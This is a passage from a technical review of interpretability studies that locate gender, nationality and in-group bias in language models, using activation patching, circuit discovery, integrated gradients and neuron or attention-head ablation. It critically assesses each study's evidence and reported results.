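Dividing both sides by *y*(nurse, nurse) makes the left side the total effect minus the direct effect, and the right side the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues plotted one side against the other for attention heads on WinoBias, where the two words are "she" and "he", and got a line with slope 1.04 and intercept 0.00 (R² = 0.78).

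This is weak evidence for a single head, because a head that does nothing satisfies the equation exactly. Patching all the heads at once is a better test, and the sum of the direct and indirect effects is still close to the total effect. The same test is uninformative for neurons, because patching all of them at the profession word is equivalent to changing the word, which makes the direct effect zero by definition.

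### Models other than GPT-2

Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, also had a few attention heads with much larger effects than the rest. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, gave mixed results. These models fill in a blank using the words on both sides, so they have no single correct way to score a two-word continuation, and Vig and colleagues tried six methods. For the larger BERT model, the total effect on WinoBias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across these methods, and a few heads stood out under one method but not under another.

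The neuron result transferred less well. Vig and colleagues repeated the neuron experiment on five other models, and none had GPT-2's sharp drop in effect after the embeddings. In most of them the effect faded gradually with depth, and in Transformer-XL it rose through the first third of the layers.

Vig and colleagues find that larger versions of a model generally have larger total effects, but their tables contain exceptions. On the profession prompts, RoBERTa's total effect falls from 29.6 in the base version to 1.8 in the large one, and BERT's falls from 3.7 to 1.8.

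### What changing "nurse" to "man" measures

A more basic problem with the neuron experiment is that "man" is male by definition and names no profession, so the score of 13.1 after "The man said that" is the same whether the original sentence was about a nurse or a secretary. An unbiased model, with no preference after "nurse", would have an original score of 1 and still have a large total effect of 13.1 − 1 = 12.1.

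The ratio between the two scores in the worked example is about 95, and its natural logarithm, 4.55, is the sum of two parts. The model's preference for "she" after "nurse" contributes 1.98. Its preference for "he" after "man" contributes 2.57, so more than half of the effect on this scale reflects correct knowledge of English.

The same problem affects the search for components. One neuron might be inactive for "nurse" and signal "male" for "man", while another signals "female" for "nurse" and is inactive for "man". Patching either one shifts the model from "she" towards "he", so both have a positive indirect effect, but only the second contributes to the stereotype. Ablation would distinguish them, because setting the first neuron to zero on "The nurse said that" changes nothing, while setting the second to zero narrows the gap between the pronouns.

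Leaving out professions such as "actress" doesn't solve this, since it removes definitional gender from the original sentence but not from the replacement. Vig and colleagues also checked each template by inserting "man" and "woman". The expected pronoun was always more probable, by a factor of 3.0 to 55.4 for "man" and 2.5 to 45.1 for "woman". This confirms that the templates respond to gender, but also shows that the amount of definitional gender the intervention adds varies widely between templates.

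The paper's reviewers raised similar doubts. In the reports published by NeurIPS (2020), one reviewer pointed out that Vig and colleagues never define bias or connect it to the effect they measure. The same reviewer worried about hidden causes that influence both the mediator and the outcome, which are a serious problem in medical data but less so here, because the researchers set the mediator themselves. Another reviewer noted that verbs in the templates, such as "cried" and "drove", also carry stereotypes. The verb is the same in both runs, so a constant push towards one pronoun cancels out of the ratio, but for the same reason the experiment can't detect stereotypes about verbs.

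The intervention would still find the right components if the model used the same ones to represent a nurse's stereotypical gender and a woman's definitional gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides good evidence for such sharing. It found heavy overlap between the components behind the two kinds of gender in two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, greater overlap also makes these components worse targets for editing.

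The objection applies less to the attention experiment. Swapping "she" for "he" leaves both occupations in the sentence, and a model that linked neither occupation to a gender would resolve the pronoun the same way each time. Its total effect would be near zero, apart from any link between the pronoun and the continuation. But head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had identified as a coreference head in earlier work, may also serve a different legitimate purpose by helping GPT-2 resolve pronouns in sentences that involve no stereotype.

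Vig and colleagues also tried replacing professions with "person", which avoids adding male or female gender, and measuring the probability of "they". The strong concentration in early layers disappeared, and only about 30 of the 100 strongest neurons in GPT-2 Small were in the embeddings and first layer. It is hard to say what this means for the main result, because the experiment changed both the intervention and the outcome, and "they" after "The accountant said that" may refer to other people. A cleaner test would have kept "he" and "she" as the outcome.

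### What later work kept and replaced

Later researchers kept the central procedure, activation patching. Zhang and colleagues count it as one of six families of methods for locating components, alongside probing, gradients and circuit discovery. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) classifies interpretability studies in general by the kind of component they treat as the mediator and by how they search for it. *What Changed?* (2022) applied causal mediation analysis to debiased versions of GPT-2 and again found the strongest neuron effects in the first two layers.

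Many studies now use the logit difference instead of the ratio score. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models that process images whether a photograph contained, for example, a male or female nurse. When they measured the probability of "yes", every layer appeared to have the same effect, because the probabilities were already close to their limits. The logit difference showed clear differences between layers. Their prompts also keep the occupation and change only the gender word, which avoids one fault of replacing "nurse" with "man". However, the gender they change is still definitional.

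Later studies have not generally confirmed that the important heads are in the middle layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that place them in the last four layers of GPT-2, the last third of GPT-J and Llama models, and the last layer of BERT. These studies measured different things from Vig and colleagues, such as the effect of masking a head or how much it attends to demographic words, so they don't directly contradict the earlier result. A late head that always attends to the same word but copies gender from it could matter a great deal and still have no indirect effect through its attention weights.

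Vig and colleagues hoped their method could show where to intervene to reduce bias. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on six layers of one image-and-text model. The correlation between a layer's indirect effect and the reduction in bias from intervening there was only 0.33, which is indistinguishable from chance with six layers. Intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect gave almost no reduction.

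Mediation analysis also doesn't show how components connect. It can find a large effect for a neuron in the first layer and for a head in layer 5 without showing whether the head uses the neuron's output. Vig and colleagues suggested tracing specific paths as a next step, and later methods do this by patching the edges between components.

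## Finding circuits of connected components

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them, called edges, that reproduces most of a behaviour by itself. In the nurse example, it might include an early MLP, an attention head, and the edge that carries the MLP's output to the head.

Because all components read from and add to the residual stream, every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes, counting its 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output logits. These nodes have 32,491 edges between them, because each head reads the stream separately through its query, key and value weights. Counted the same way, GPT-2 Large has 810,703 edges and Llama-2 7B has about 1.6 million.

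To patch an edge, a researcher changes what one component receives from one other component. In a run on "The nurse said that", the head would receive the early MLP's output from "The man said that", while every other component would still receive the MLP's original output. Each edge is tested in a separate run on each prompt, so testing all the edges of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts would take over 32 million runs.

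### An early search with real patching

*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (Mathwin and Corlouer, 2023) describes a circuit found at a hackathon. The prompts were rhetorical questions about a named person, along the lines of "Sarah is a good friend, isn't", which the model should complete with "she". The circuit was found with automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), which patches edges one at a time and removes those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. It reached 65% of the full model's performance using 5% of the model's pairs of attention head and word position.

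One of the contest's judges thought the 5% figure exaggerated the result, since most words in the sentence are irrelevant and the pairs at those positions drop out automatically. The judge also questioned the contrast prompt, which replaced the name with "That person". This removes the name as well as its gender, so the circuit may include heads that only locate a name. A name of the other gender would have isolated gender better.

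Mathwin and Corlouer also found a circuit that did better than the full model. A circuit is meant to reproduce the model's behavior, so this one probably left out components that work against the right pronoun. Both circuits match pronouns to a name's gender, and neither involves a stereotype. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) later applied automated circuit discovery to gender bias in the same model, as one of three ways to choose which parts to edit.

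### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patching runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives the edge from component *u* to component *v* this score:

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

Here *z* is the output of *u* on the original prompt and *z*′ is its output on the contrast prompt. For each number that *v* reads, the gradient *g* gives the rate at which the bias score changes when that number changes slightly. Multiplying the change in *u*'s output by the gradient item by item and adding the products estimates how much patching the edge would change the bias score. For example, if the output of *u* changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated change in the bias score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

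Running the model once on each prompt in a pair gives *z* and *z*′ for every component. One backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, then gives *g* for every component. Three passes per pair are therefore enough, however many edges the model has. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that, for *n* prompts and *k* components, real patching needs a number of runs proportional to *n* × *k*, while the estimate needs a number proportional to *n*. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

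A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and replacing "nurse" with "man" is a large one. Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with real patching in a small model that completes documentation for Python code, and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, which they took to mean the estimates were about twice too large. But a correlation this weak would produce a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread, so the slope alone doesn't show overestimation. On two of three tasks, their top-ranked edges still matched circuits worked out by hand better than ACDC's edges did.

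The estimate can also miss an important edge completely. If small changes don't affect the bias score, the gradient is zero, even though a full patch might change the output considerably. This always happens when the score is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models, because that divergence is at its minimum before any patching.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients:

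score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ − *z*) · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*

Each *g*ₖ comes from a run on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′), where *x* is the embeddings of the original prompt and *x*′ those of the contrast prompt. Hanna and colleagues used *m* = 5, so the first blend is one-fifth "nurse" and four-fifths "man", and the last is the original prompt. This needs five backward passes instead of one.

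### Checking that a circuit reproduces the behaviour

Edge scores are only a ranking. To test the circuit itself, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the contrast prompt. They then calculate faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*C* − *B*′) / (*B* − *B*′)

*C* is the circuit's bias score, *B* is the full model's score on the original prompt, and *B*′ is its score on the contrast prompt. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole difference in score between the prompts, and 0 means it reproduces none.

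One of their six tasks used 986 of the profession prompts from Vig and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, split equally between male- and female-stereotyped professions. Both versions of edge attribution patching found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, using a few per cent of the model's edges. With 500 edges or fewer, real patching found more faithful circuits. This is good evidence that a small part of GPT-2 Small can reproduce its pronoun choice on these prompts. But the contrast prompts contain "man" or "woman", so the circuit reproduces how the model treats words that are gendered by definition as well as the stereotype.

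### How many edges the bias needs

Chandna and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 7B by edge attribution patching, then ablated them starting with the highest-ranked. Their score was the total probability of positive words, or, for gender bias, of male words, among the ten most likely next words. It fell by 90% once they ablated 40% of the edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, or 60% in GPT-2 Large. They concluded that bias is located in a few edges. But if these percentages refer to all the edges in a model, 40% is about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 640,000 in Llama-2. Ablating that many would probably stop a model from producing sensible words, and they don't report ablating random edges for comparison.

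Prama and colleagues made a stronger claim about "us versus them" bias. They wrote 660 prompts by putting 165 identities, from political and religious groups to sports fans, into four sentence frames such as "We are so" and "We tend to". They tested the same three models and Llama-3 8B, and ranked edges separately for "we" prompts and matching "they" prompts.

Their first test of localization compares the full models with circuits made of the 30 highest-ranked edges, which they say recover a substantial portion of the signal. The first two columns of the table show the gap between the circuit's score and the full model's score, as a share of the full model's score.

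| Model | Gap with 30 edges, "we" prompts | Gap with 30 edges, "they" prompts | Bias reduction from patching the top 1% of edges | Bias reduction from patching random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 61% | 69% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Large | 86% | 76% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 81% | 85% | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 64% | 71% | 36% | 10% |

Most of the signal is therefore missing in every model. Thirty edges is less than 0.1% of the total, so a circuit of several hundred might still do well. But even the signal that seems to remain may not come from the circuit. The faithfulness formula subtracts the score of the contrast prompt, but Prama and colleagues don't. For GPT-2 Small on "we" prompts, the gap was 0.168 out of 0.277. If the "abc" prompts score 0.109, a circuit with no edges would leave the same gap.

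Their second test measured how the total attribution score, the same quantity they used to rank the edges, changed as they removed edges from the top of the ranking. The score fell by 90% or more within the first 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. This looks like much stronger localization, but removing the highest-scoring edges must remove a large share of the total score, whatever happens to the model's output.

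Patching measures the output directly, and its effects are much smaller. Overwriting the top 1% of edges with activations from the "abc" prompt reduced the measured bias by 3% to 36%, compared with 2% to 10% for equally many edges drawn at random from the highly active ones. The top-ranked edges influenced the bias two to four times as much as the random ones. In GPT-2 Small, patching 10% of the edges reduced the bias by only 15%, about five times the reduction from patching the top 1%.

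The Llama results are harder to interpret because the reduction stops growing. In Llama-3 it was 36% with the top 1% of edges and 35% with the top 10%. Patching every edge would be the same as running the "abc" prompt, so the reduction can't exceed the difference between the two prompts' scores. If that difference is about 36%, the top 1% of edges accounts for nearly all of it, which would be a strong case of localization. Checking this requires the "abc" score, which is missing.

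It is also unclear whether these edges carry a difference between "us" and "them". The full models' main score was higher on "they" prompts than on "we" prompts in all four cases (0.293 versus 0.277 in GPT-2 Small, for example). Unless Prama and colleagues reversed the sign for "they" prompts, which their formula doesn't indicate, the models' next words were more positive about "them". The expected bias did appear in the models' 30-token continuations of 75 prompt pairs, but the edge rankings are based on the next-word scores.

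### Whether the same edges recur

A small change in wording can produce a different circuit. Chandna and colleagues found that the prompts "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" share few top edges, although the prompts mean nearly the same thing, but that their prompts about a doctor being scolded and a doctor being praised share many.

The bias itself also changed with the wording. After the plain prompt, GPT-2 Small gave mostly positive continuations for 92 of the 224 nationalities. With "As expected" in front, it did so for 141, so at least 49 nationalities switched from negative to positive. Within a single wording, the circuits for the positive and negative groups overlap heavily. The top edges seem to depend more on the prompt's wording than on whether the continuations are positive or negative. They also depend on the kind of bias, since the nationality and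 gender circuits barely overlap.

The two studies also disagree about which layers matter. In GPT-2 Small, Chandna and colleagues found most of the important edges in layers 2 to 6, while Prama and colleagues found that they peak at layers 8 and 9. In Llama-2, Chandna and colleagues found them in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, and Prama and colleagues mainly in layers 16 to 23. Different biases may well depend on different layers, but the methods also differ. Prama and colleagues score edges into an attention head only through the head's value vectors, so their ranking omits edges that affect where a head attends.

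The circuits for "we" and "they" prompts share 76% of their top 300 edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Prama and colleagues suggest that larger models handle the two framings more separately, though they caution against treating this as a scaling law. The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the drop from 51% to 33%.

They argued that even 33% is high because random draws from all the edges overlap by less than 1%. This is an easy comparison to pass, since unrelated tasks often use some of the same important edges. Hanna and colleagues provide a stricter comparison for GPT-2 Small. They divided the number of edges two circuits share by the total number of distinct edges in both, and got about 0.4 for closely related tasks and often 0.05 to 0.15 for the rest. By this measure, a 76% overlap between two 300-edge circuits is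 about 0.61, and a 33% overlap is about 0.20. The "we" and "they" circuits in GPT-2 Small are therefore very similar, while those in Llama-3 appear only slightly more alike than circuits for unrelated tasks, although that baseline comes from a different model.

Fine-tuning changes the top edges too, even when the new text is unrelated to bias. After Prama and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on Shakespeare, only 2% of its top "we" edges remained. GPT-2 Small kept 92% after training on Shakespeare and 98% after training designed to reduce the bias. Chandna and colleagues also trained their models on Shakespeare, and the top edges changed noticeably, although they say the bias stayed the same. Neither study reports how much the edge ranking differs between two halves of the prompts in an unchanged model, so some of these changes could be noise.

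One fine-tuning result is hard to explain. After debiasing, none of Llama-3's top edges for "we" prompts remained, but 84% of the top edges for both prompt types combined did. The combined ranking was already odd before fine-tuning. The edge from the MLP in layer 30 to the MLP in layer 31 was the strongest for both "we" and "they" prompts, scoring about 6 on each. Yet it is missing from the combined top three, where the highest score is 3.1. This could happen if the edge's scores for the two prompt types had opposite signs and cancelled out when combined.

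Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits perform the same function. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming an item's category, such as gems for diamonds, with one for matching a capital to its country. The overlap between their components was 0.58. The category circuit reproduced 61% of the behaviour on capitals, but the capital circuit reproduced only 20% of the behaviour on categories. Unlike a count of shared edges, a similar test would show whether the "we" circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on "they" prompts.

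### Whether the edges are specific to bias

An edge can matter for biased output because the model relies on it for all output. In GPT-2 Small, Chandna and colleagues ranked the edge from the input to the first MLP highest for gender bias. Hanna and colleagues found the same edge essential for reproducing subject–verb agreement. For nationality bias, Chandna and colleagues' top-ranked edge runs from the last MLP to the logits, which every next-word prediction depends on.

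Chandna and colleagues tested for shared use by patching the top edges and measuring two language skills, judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognizing names of people and places. The results vary widely:

- In GPT-2 Small, patching 400 edges reduced bias on the plain nationality prompts by 36%, but performance on the two skills fell by 23% and 20%.
- In the same model, patching the edges for the scolded-doctor prompts reduced gender bias by 22%, with losses of only 0.7% and 2.7%.
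- In Llama-2, patching 3,000 edges reduced bias on the "As expected" prompts by 35% and changed the two skills by 0.01% each.
- In GPT-2 Large, patching 1,000 edges increased bias on the plain nationality prompts by 9%.

They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between debiasing and general performance, but the second and third results show that the trade-off can be very small. The larger losses may also be partly due to the test. For the language tasks, the replacement activations came from sentences with nouns changed to "XYZ" or with two words swapped. Using activations from these altered sentences would make a model worse at judging grammar even if the edges had nothing to do with bias.

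Prama and colleagues included the random-edge comparison that this experiment lacked, and the results weaken their conclusion. Patching the top 1% of edges in Llama-3 lowered performance on grammatical judgements by 21% and on choosing sensible continuations by 54%. Patching random edges lowered them by 19% and 50%. In the other models, patching random edges also did about as much damage, and sometimes more. The grammar figures also seem to be based on fewer than 60 correct answers (12/58 and 11/58 in Llama-3), so the difference of two percentage points may come from a single sentence.

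They interpret the damage as entanglement between bias and general language ability. Their stated criterion for entanglement was broad damage relative to random edges, and the results don't meet it. The results show only that overwriting 1% of a model's edges is harmful wherever those edges are. The bias edges may still be entangled with language ability, but this edit is too crude to show whether they are.

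Outperforming random edges is also weak evidence that a circuit is specific to one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks, including addition and science questions but not bias, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each task's circuit consisted of the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. For most tasks, ablating this circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number and type of components chosen at random.

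But ablating another task's circuit usually did almost as much harm. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Ablating another task's circuit might likewise reduce bias almost as much as ablating the bias circuit. Ablating the circuit for addition and comparing the two reductions in bias would test this directly, but neither Chandna and colleagues nor Prama and colleagues ran such a comparison.

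The choice of method influenced these circuits more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani also ranked components by relevance patching, which uses a different signal in place of the gradient. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients.

Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more task-specific. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. If bias follows the same pattern, editing the neurons behind one biased sentence could leave other abilities intact but fail to change another biased sentence.

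## Scoring single neurons and attention heads and switching them off

Many attempts to remove social bias target single components rather than the edges between them. The researcher gives every neuron or attention head a bias score, switches off those with the highest scores, and tests the model again. Some studies of this kind report a large fall in bias with almost no damage to the model. In others, the bias barely changes, or it rises.

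### Integrated gradients for neurons

The most direct way to score neurons is to ablate them one at a time, but Llama-7B has 483,328 of them, counting those in its attention heads. Integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues used for edges, can estimate many contributions at once. For neurons, the path usually starts at zero instead of at a contrast prompt:

share = *w* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*

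Here *w* is the neuron's activation on the prompt, and each *g*ₖ is the gradient of the bias score when the activation is at *k*/*m* of its normal value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 after "The nurse said that", and each unit of activation widens the gap between "she" and "he" by an average of 1.5 percentage points (both figures are invented). Its share is then 3 points of the 19.3-point gap.

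If the researcher scales one neuron at a time, the neuron's share matches the effect of setting it to zero, apart from a small error from the limited number of steps. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together is faster, but then only the sum of their shares matches the effect of setting the whole layer to zero, and a single neuron's share may not match the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, adapted this method to social bias in BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models from 2018 and 2019. Their bias score was the absolute gap between the probabilities of two groups, such as "female" and "male" as completions of "The gender of this lonely person is". They then zeroed every neuron whose share of this gap was at least a fifth of the largest share. Of BERT's roughly 37,000 neurons, the method selected an average of about 1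 for gender and 15 for ethnicity.

On StereoSet, the rate of stereotyped choices fell from 56.9% to 52.8% in BERT and from 62.5% to 57.4% in RoBERTa. StereoSet's language score, the percentage of items in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to a nonsensical one, fell by less than one point in both models. This result depended on scoring neurons for the gap between the groups' probabilities. When Liu and colleagues instead scored neurons for each group's probability separately and zeroed both sets, RoBERTa's language score fell from 91.7% to 30.6%. Those neurons probably help the model produce any suitable word in that position.

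The neurons were specific to narrow stereotypes. For ethnicity in BERT, about 11 of the 15 neurons stayed the same when only the sentence template changed. When the pair of groups or the type of adjective changed, the average overlap was 0.3 neurons. Anyone using this method would therefore need a different set of neurons for almost every stereotype.

### Neuron edits in Llama models

Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, moved from masked models to Llama-7B and four related models. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the predicted word, then looked for earlier neurons that activate the high-scoring ones. One neuron in layer 20 makes the model more likely to predict "herself", "mother" and "woman". Its activation was 1.09 after "The nurse is a" and −0.03 after "The guard is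 a". Zeroing this neuron to reduce bias could also weaken the model's use of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother".

The same search ranked two neurons in layer 2 among its top ten across 1,000 gender-bias prompts, even though they respond to the marker at the start of every text. The model processes this marker before any occupation, so these neurons can't carry a stereotype about nurses. Zeroing just these two lowered reading-comprehension accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% and arithmetic accuracy from 51.9% to 7.5%. Like some of the top-ranked edges, they score highly for bias because almost every prediction depends on them.

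Yu and Ananiadou therefore screened 150 high-scoring neurons. They excluded those that act at the opening marker, then zeroed the rest one at a time while measuring both gender bias and arithmetic performance. They kept 50 for the final edit. The table gives their results for Llama-7B. The combined StereoSet score is the language score multiplied by a penalty for preferring either stereotypes or anti-stereotypes, and 100 is ideal. The WinoGender figure is the difference between the model's scores for paired sentences, and 0 is ideal.

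| Llama-7B | StereoSet, combined | WinoGender difference | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 neurons, with screening | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons, earlier scoring method without screening | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The screened edit did no measurable harm, and the reading result is good evidence of this because the reading test was not used in the selection. But the edit removed little bias. If the language score stayed the same, the gain on StereoSet means that stereotyped choices fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The unscreened edit has much better bias scores, but its reading accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Vicuna-7B, another selection method cut the WinoGender difference from 1.16 to 0.13 but also reduced accuracy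 on a two-choice reasoning test to chance. A model that has lost most of its abilities may look fair because it no longer has consistent preferences of any kind.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, tested the gap method from Liu and colleagues on newer Llama models and found it unreliable. They suggest that single neurons in the early layers of a deep model have too little influence on the output. Their own method scores only the numbers in the final vector, which determines the logits. It comes in two versions, both based on integrated gradients:

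- The forward version uses prompts such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". Its bias score is 1 divided by the entropy of the model's distribution over the groups, which is high when one group gets most of the probability.
- The backward version names the group and lets the model choose a stereotyped word. Its bias score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence between each group's distribution over those words and the mean of all the groups' distributions.

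Lin and colleagues then set a chosen fraction of the highest-scoring numbers to a constant value. In the table, BBQ accuracy is an average over gender, nationality and religion, and the WinoBias gap is the difference in percentage points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices.

| Model and method | StereoSet gender, stereotyped | StereoSet gender, language | BBQ, ambiguous | BBQ, answer in text | WinoBias gap |
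|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, unedited | 77.3% | 100% | 54.5% | 91.2% | 25.3 |
| Forward | 68.8% | 100% | 66.5% | 88.9% | 5.1 |
| Backward | 69.8% | 98.4% | 74.5% | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| Gap method | 77.3% | 100% | 59.0% | 89.5% | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, unedited | 82.4% | 97.7% | 59.0% | 84.6% | 91.4 |
| Forward | 69.6% | 97.7% | 68.8% | 81.6% | 18.7 |
| Backward | 67.5% | 98.4% | 68.1% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
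| Gap method | 44.7% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 75.8% | 0.3 |

These are the largest reductions that any of the neuron studies achieved without obvious damage. In Llama-3.1, the forward version also brought StereoSet closer to balance than 50 random selections of the same size. However, the edit reveals little about where the stereotype arises. The final vector contains the combined output of every layer, and holding one of its numbers constant makes that number add the same amount to a word's logit for every prompt. The method is therefore more like correcting the output than removing a mechanism.

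### Neurons that respond to stereotypes but barely affect the output

Some studies score neurons by comparing their activations on two kinds of text. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a neuron that mainly promotes names of professions. Its activation is 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". The neuron responds to the gender word, but the activations alone don't show how much the neuron changes the model's choice of job.

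D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found that this difference between response and effect can be very large. D'Souza first compared GPT-2 Small's activations on stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and nonsensical StereoSet sentences, and ranked neurons by the ratio between these activations, which reached more than 700,000. D'Souza then ablated the top 100 neurons in each of the embeddings, the attention heads and the MLP outputs, one neuron at a time. The average effect on the log-likelihood of the stereotyped sentence was at most 0.03%, and 41% to 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

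The ratio may explain much of this failure. An enormous ratio usually means the denominator is close to zero. A neuron with activations of 0.0007 and 0.000000001 has a ratio of 700,000 but contributes almost nothing in either case.

D'Souza's second experiment avoids this problem. A probe distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B. Disabling the 5% of attention neurons that mattered most to the probe reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed about 400 such neurons in GPT-2 Small itself, the rate of stereotyped choices fell only from 55.97% to 55.85%. The same procedure in Llama lowered the rate from 58.22% to 57.68%.

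The probe's input sentences already contained the stereotyped word, such as "dirty" instead of "clean". Neurons that respond to "dirty" once it has appeared may not be the ones that made it likely. A probe on GPT-2's embeddings alone, before any layer had run, was also 73% accurate, so much of what the probes detected may be the meaning of the words.

### Scores without a direction

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared activations on 70 pairs of English prompts, such as "The Christian was applying for the job. The interviewer thought" and the same text with "Muslim". They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference between its activations on the two prompts. They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the 131,072 MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, and up to 20 in the 3B version. The table shows the effect of zeroing the religion neurons on BBQ's religion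 questions. A positive BBQ score means a lean towards the stereotype, and 0 means no lean.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answer in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Martra and colleagues attribute these reversals to the absolute value in their score. If one neuron pushes the model towards a stereotype about Muslims and another pushes equally hard against it, both get the same score. Zeroing the first reduces the bias and zeroing the second increases it, so the overall effect depends on which kind dominates the selected set. Their text samples are consistent with this. After they zeroed five neurons for race, one continuation no longer had a police officer threatening to shoot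 a Black man, but in another the neighbours of a Latino family "started to hate them".

Some of the change may also be noise. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means that stereotyped answers outnumbered anti-stereotyped ones by 22 instead of 32, a difference that five changed answers could produce. The larger model's fall from 6.00% to 1.50% would take at least 14 changed answers, so it is harder to dismiss as noise.

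The paper's main claim about side effects is that the 1B model kept 99.49% of its general ability with at most 40 neurons zeroed. That figure is an average over four edits of 5 or 20 neurons. None of the ability tests covers the 40-neuron edit, which increased the religion bias. Retention is also a lenient measure for a model this small. The unedited model scored 32% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, so random guessing would count as 78% retention.

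Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability rely on separable circuits. But zeroing any 20 of 131,072 neurons would probably leave general ability intact, and the experiments don't zero random neurons for comparison. An edit would be evidence of separability only if it reliably reduced the bias and left everything else intact.

### Scoring and repairing attention heads

Attention heads are easier to test than neurons because there are far fewer of them. *Bias A-head?* (2023) multiplies each head's output by a mask variable, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. The gradient of a bias score with respect to this variable estimates how much the score would change if the head were turned down slightly.

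Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, argues that the way one changes a head matters as much as which head one picks. Jahan ranked heads by how sensitive a model's loss on WinoBias pronouns is to their attention weights, then took the top 20. For each of them, Jahan recorded the output on up to 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in pronoun gender and found the four directions that account for most of the differences. The repair subtracts the part of the head's output along these directions and keeps the rest:

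*x*′ = *x* − *V*ᵀ*Vx*

Here *x* is the head's output and the rows of *V* are the four directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a single gender direction from word embeddings in the same way.

In GPT-2, the repair reduced the average gap between the two pronouns' probabilities from 15.3 to 9.8 points, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 71 to 76. Zeroing the top heads reduced the gap to 10.5 points but raised perplexity to 96. In BERT, the repair reduced the gap from 46.0 to 19.1 points with no loss of quality. The different rankings that Jahan tried shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads, so the repair does less damage mostly because it is a gentler edit than zeroing.

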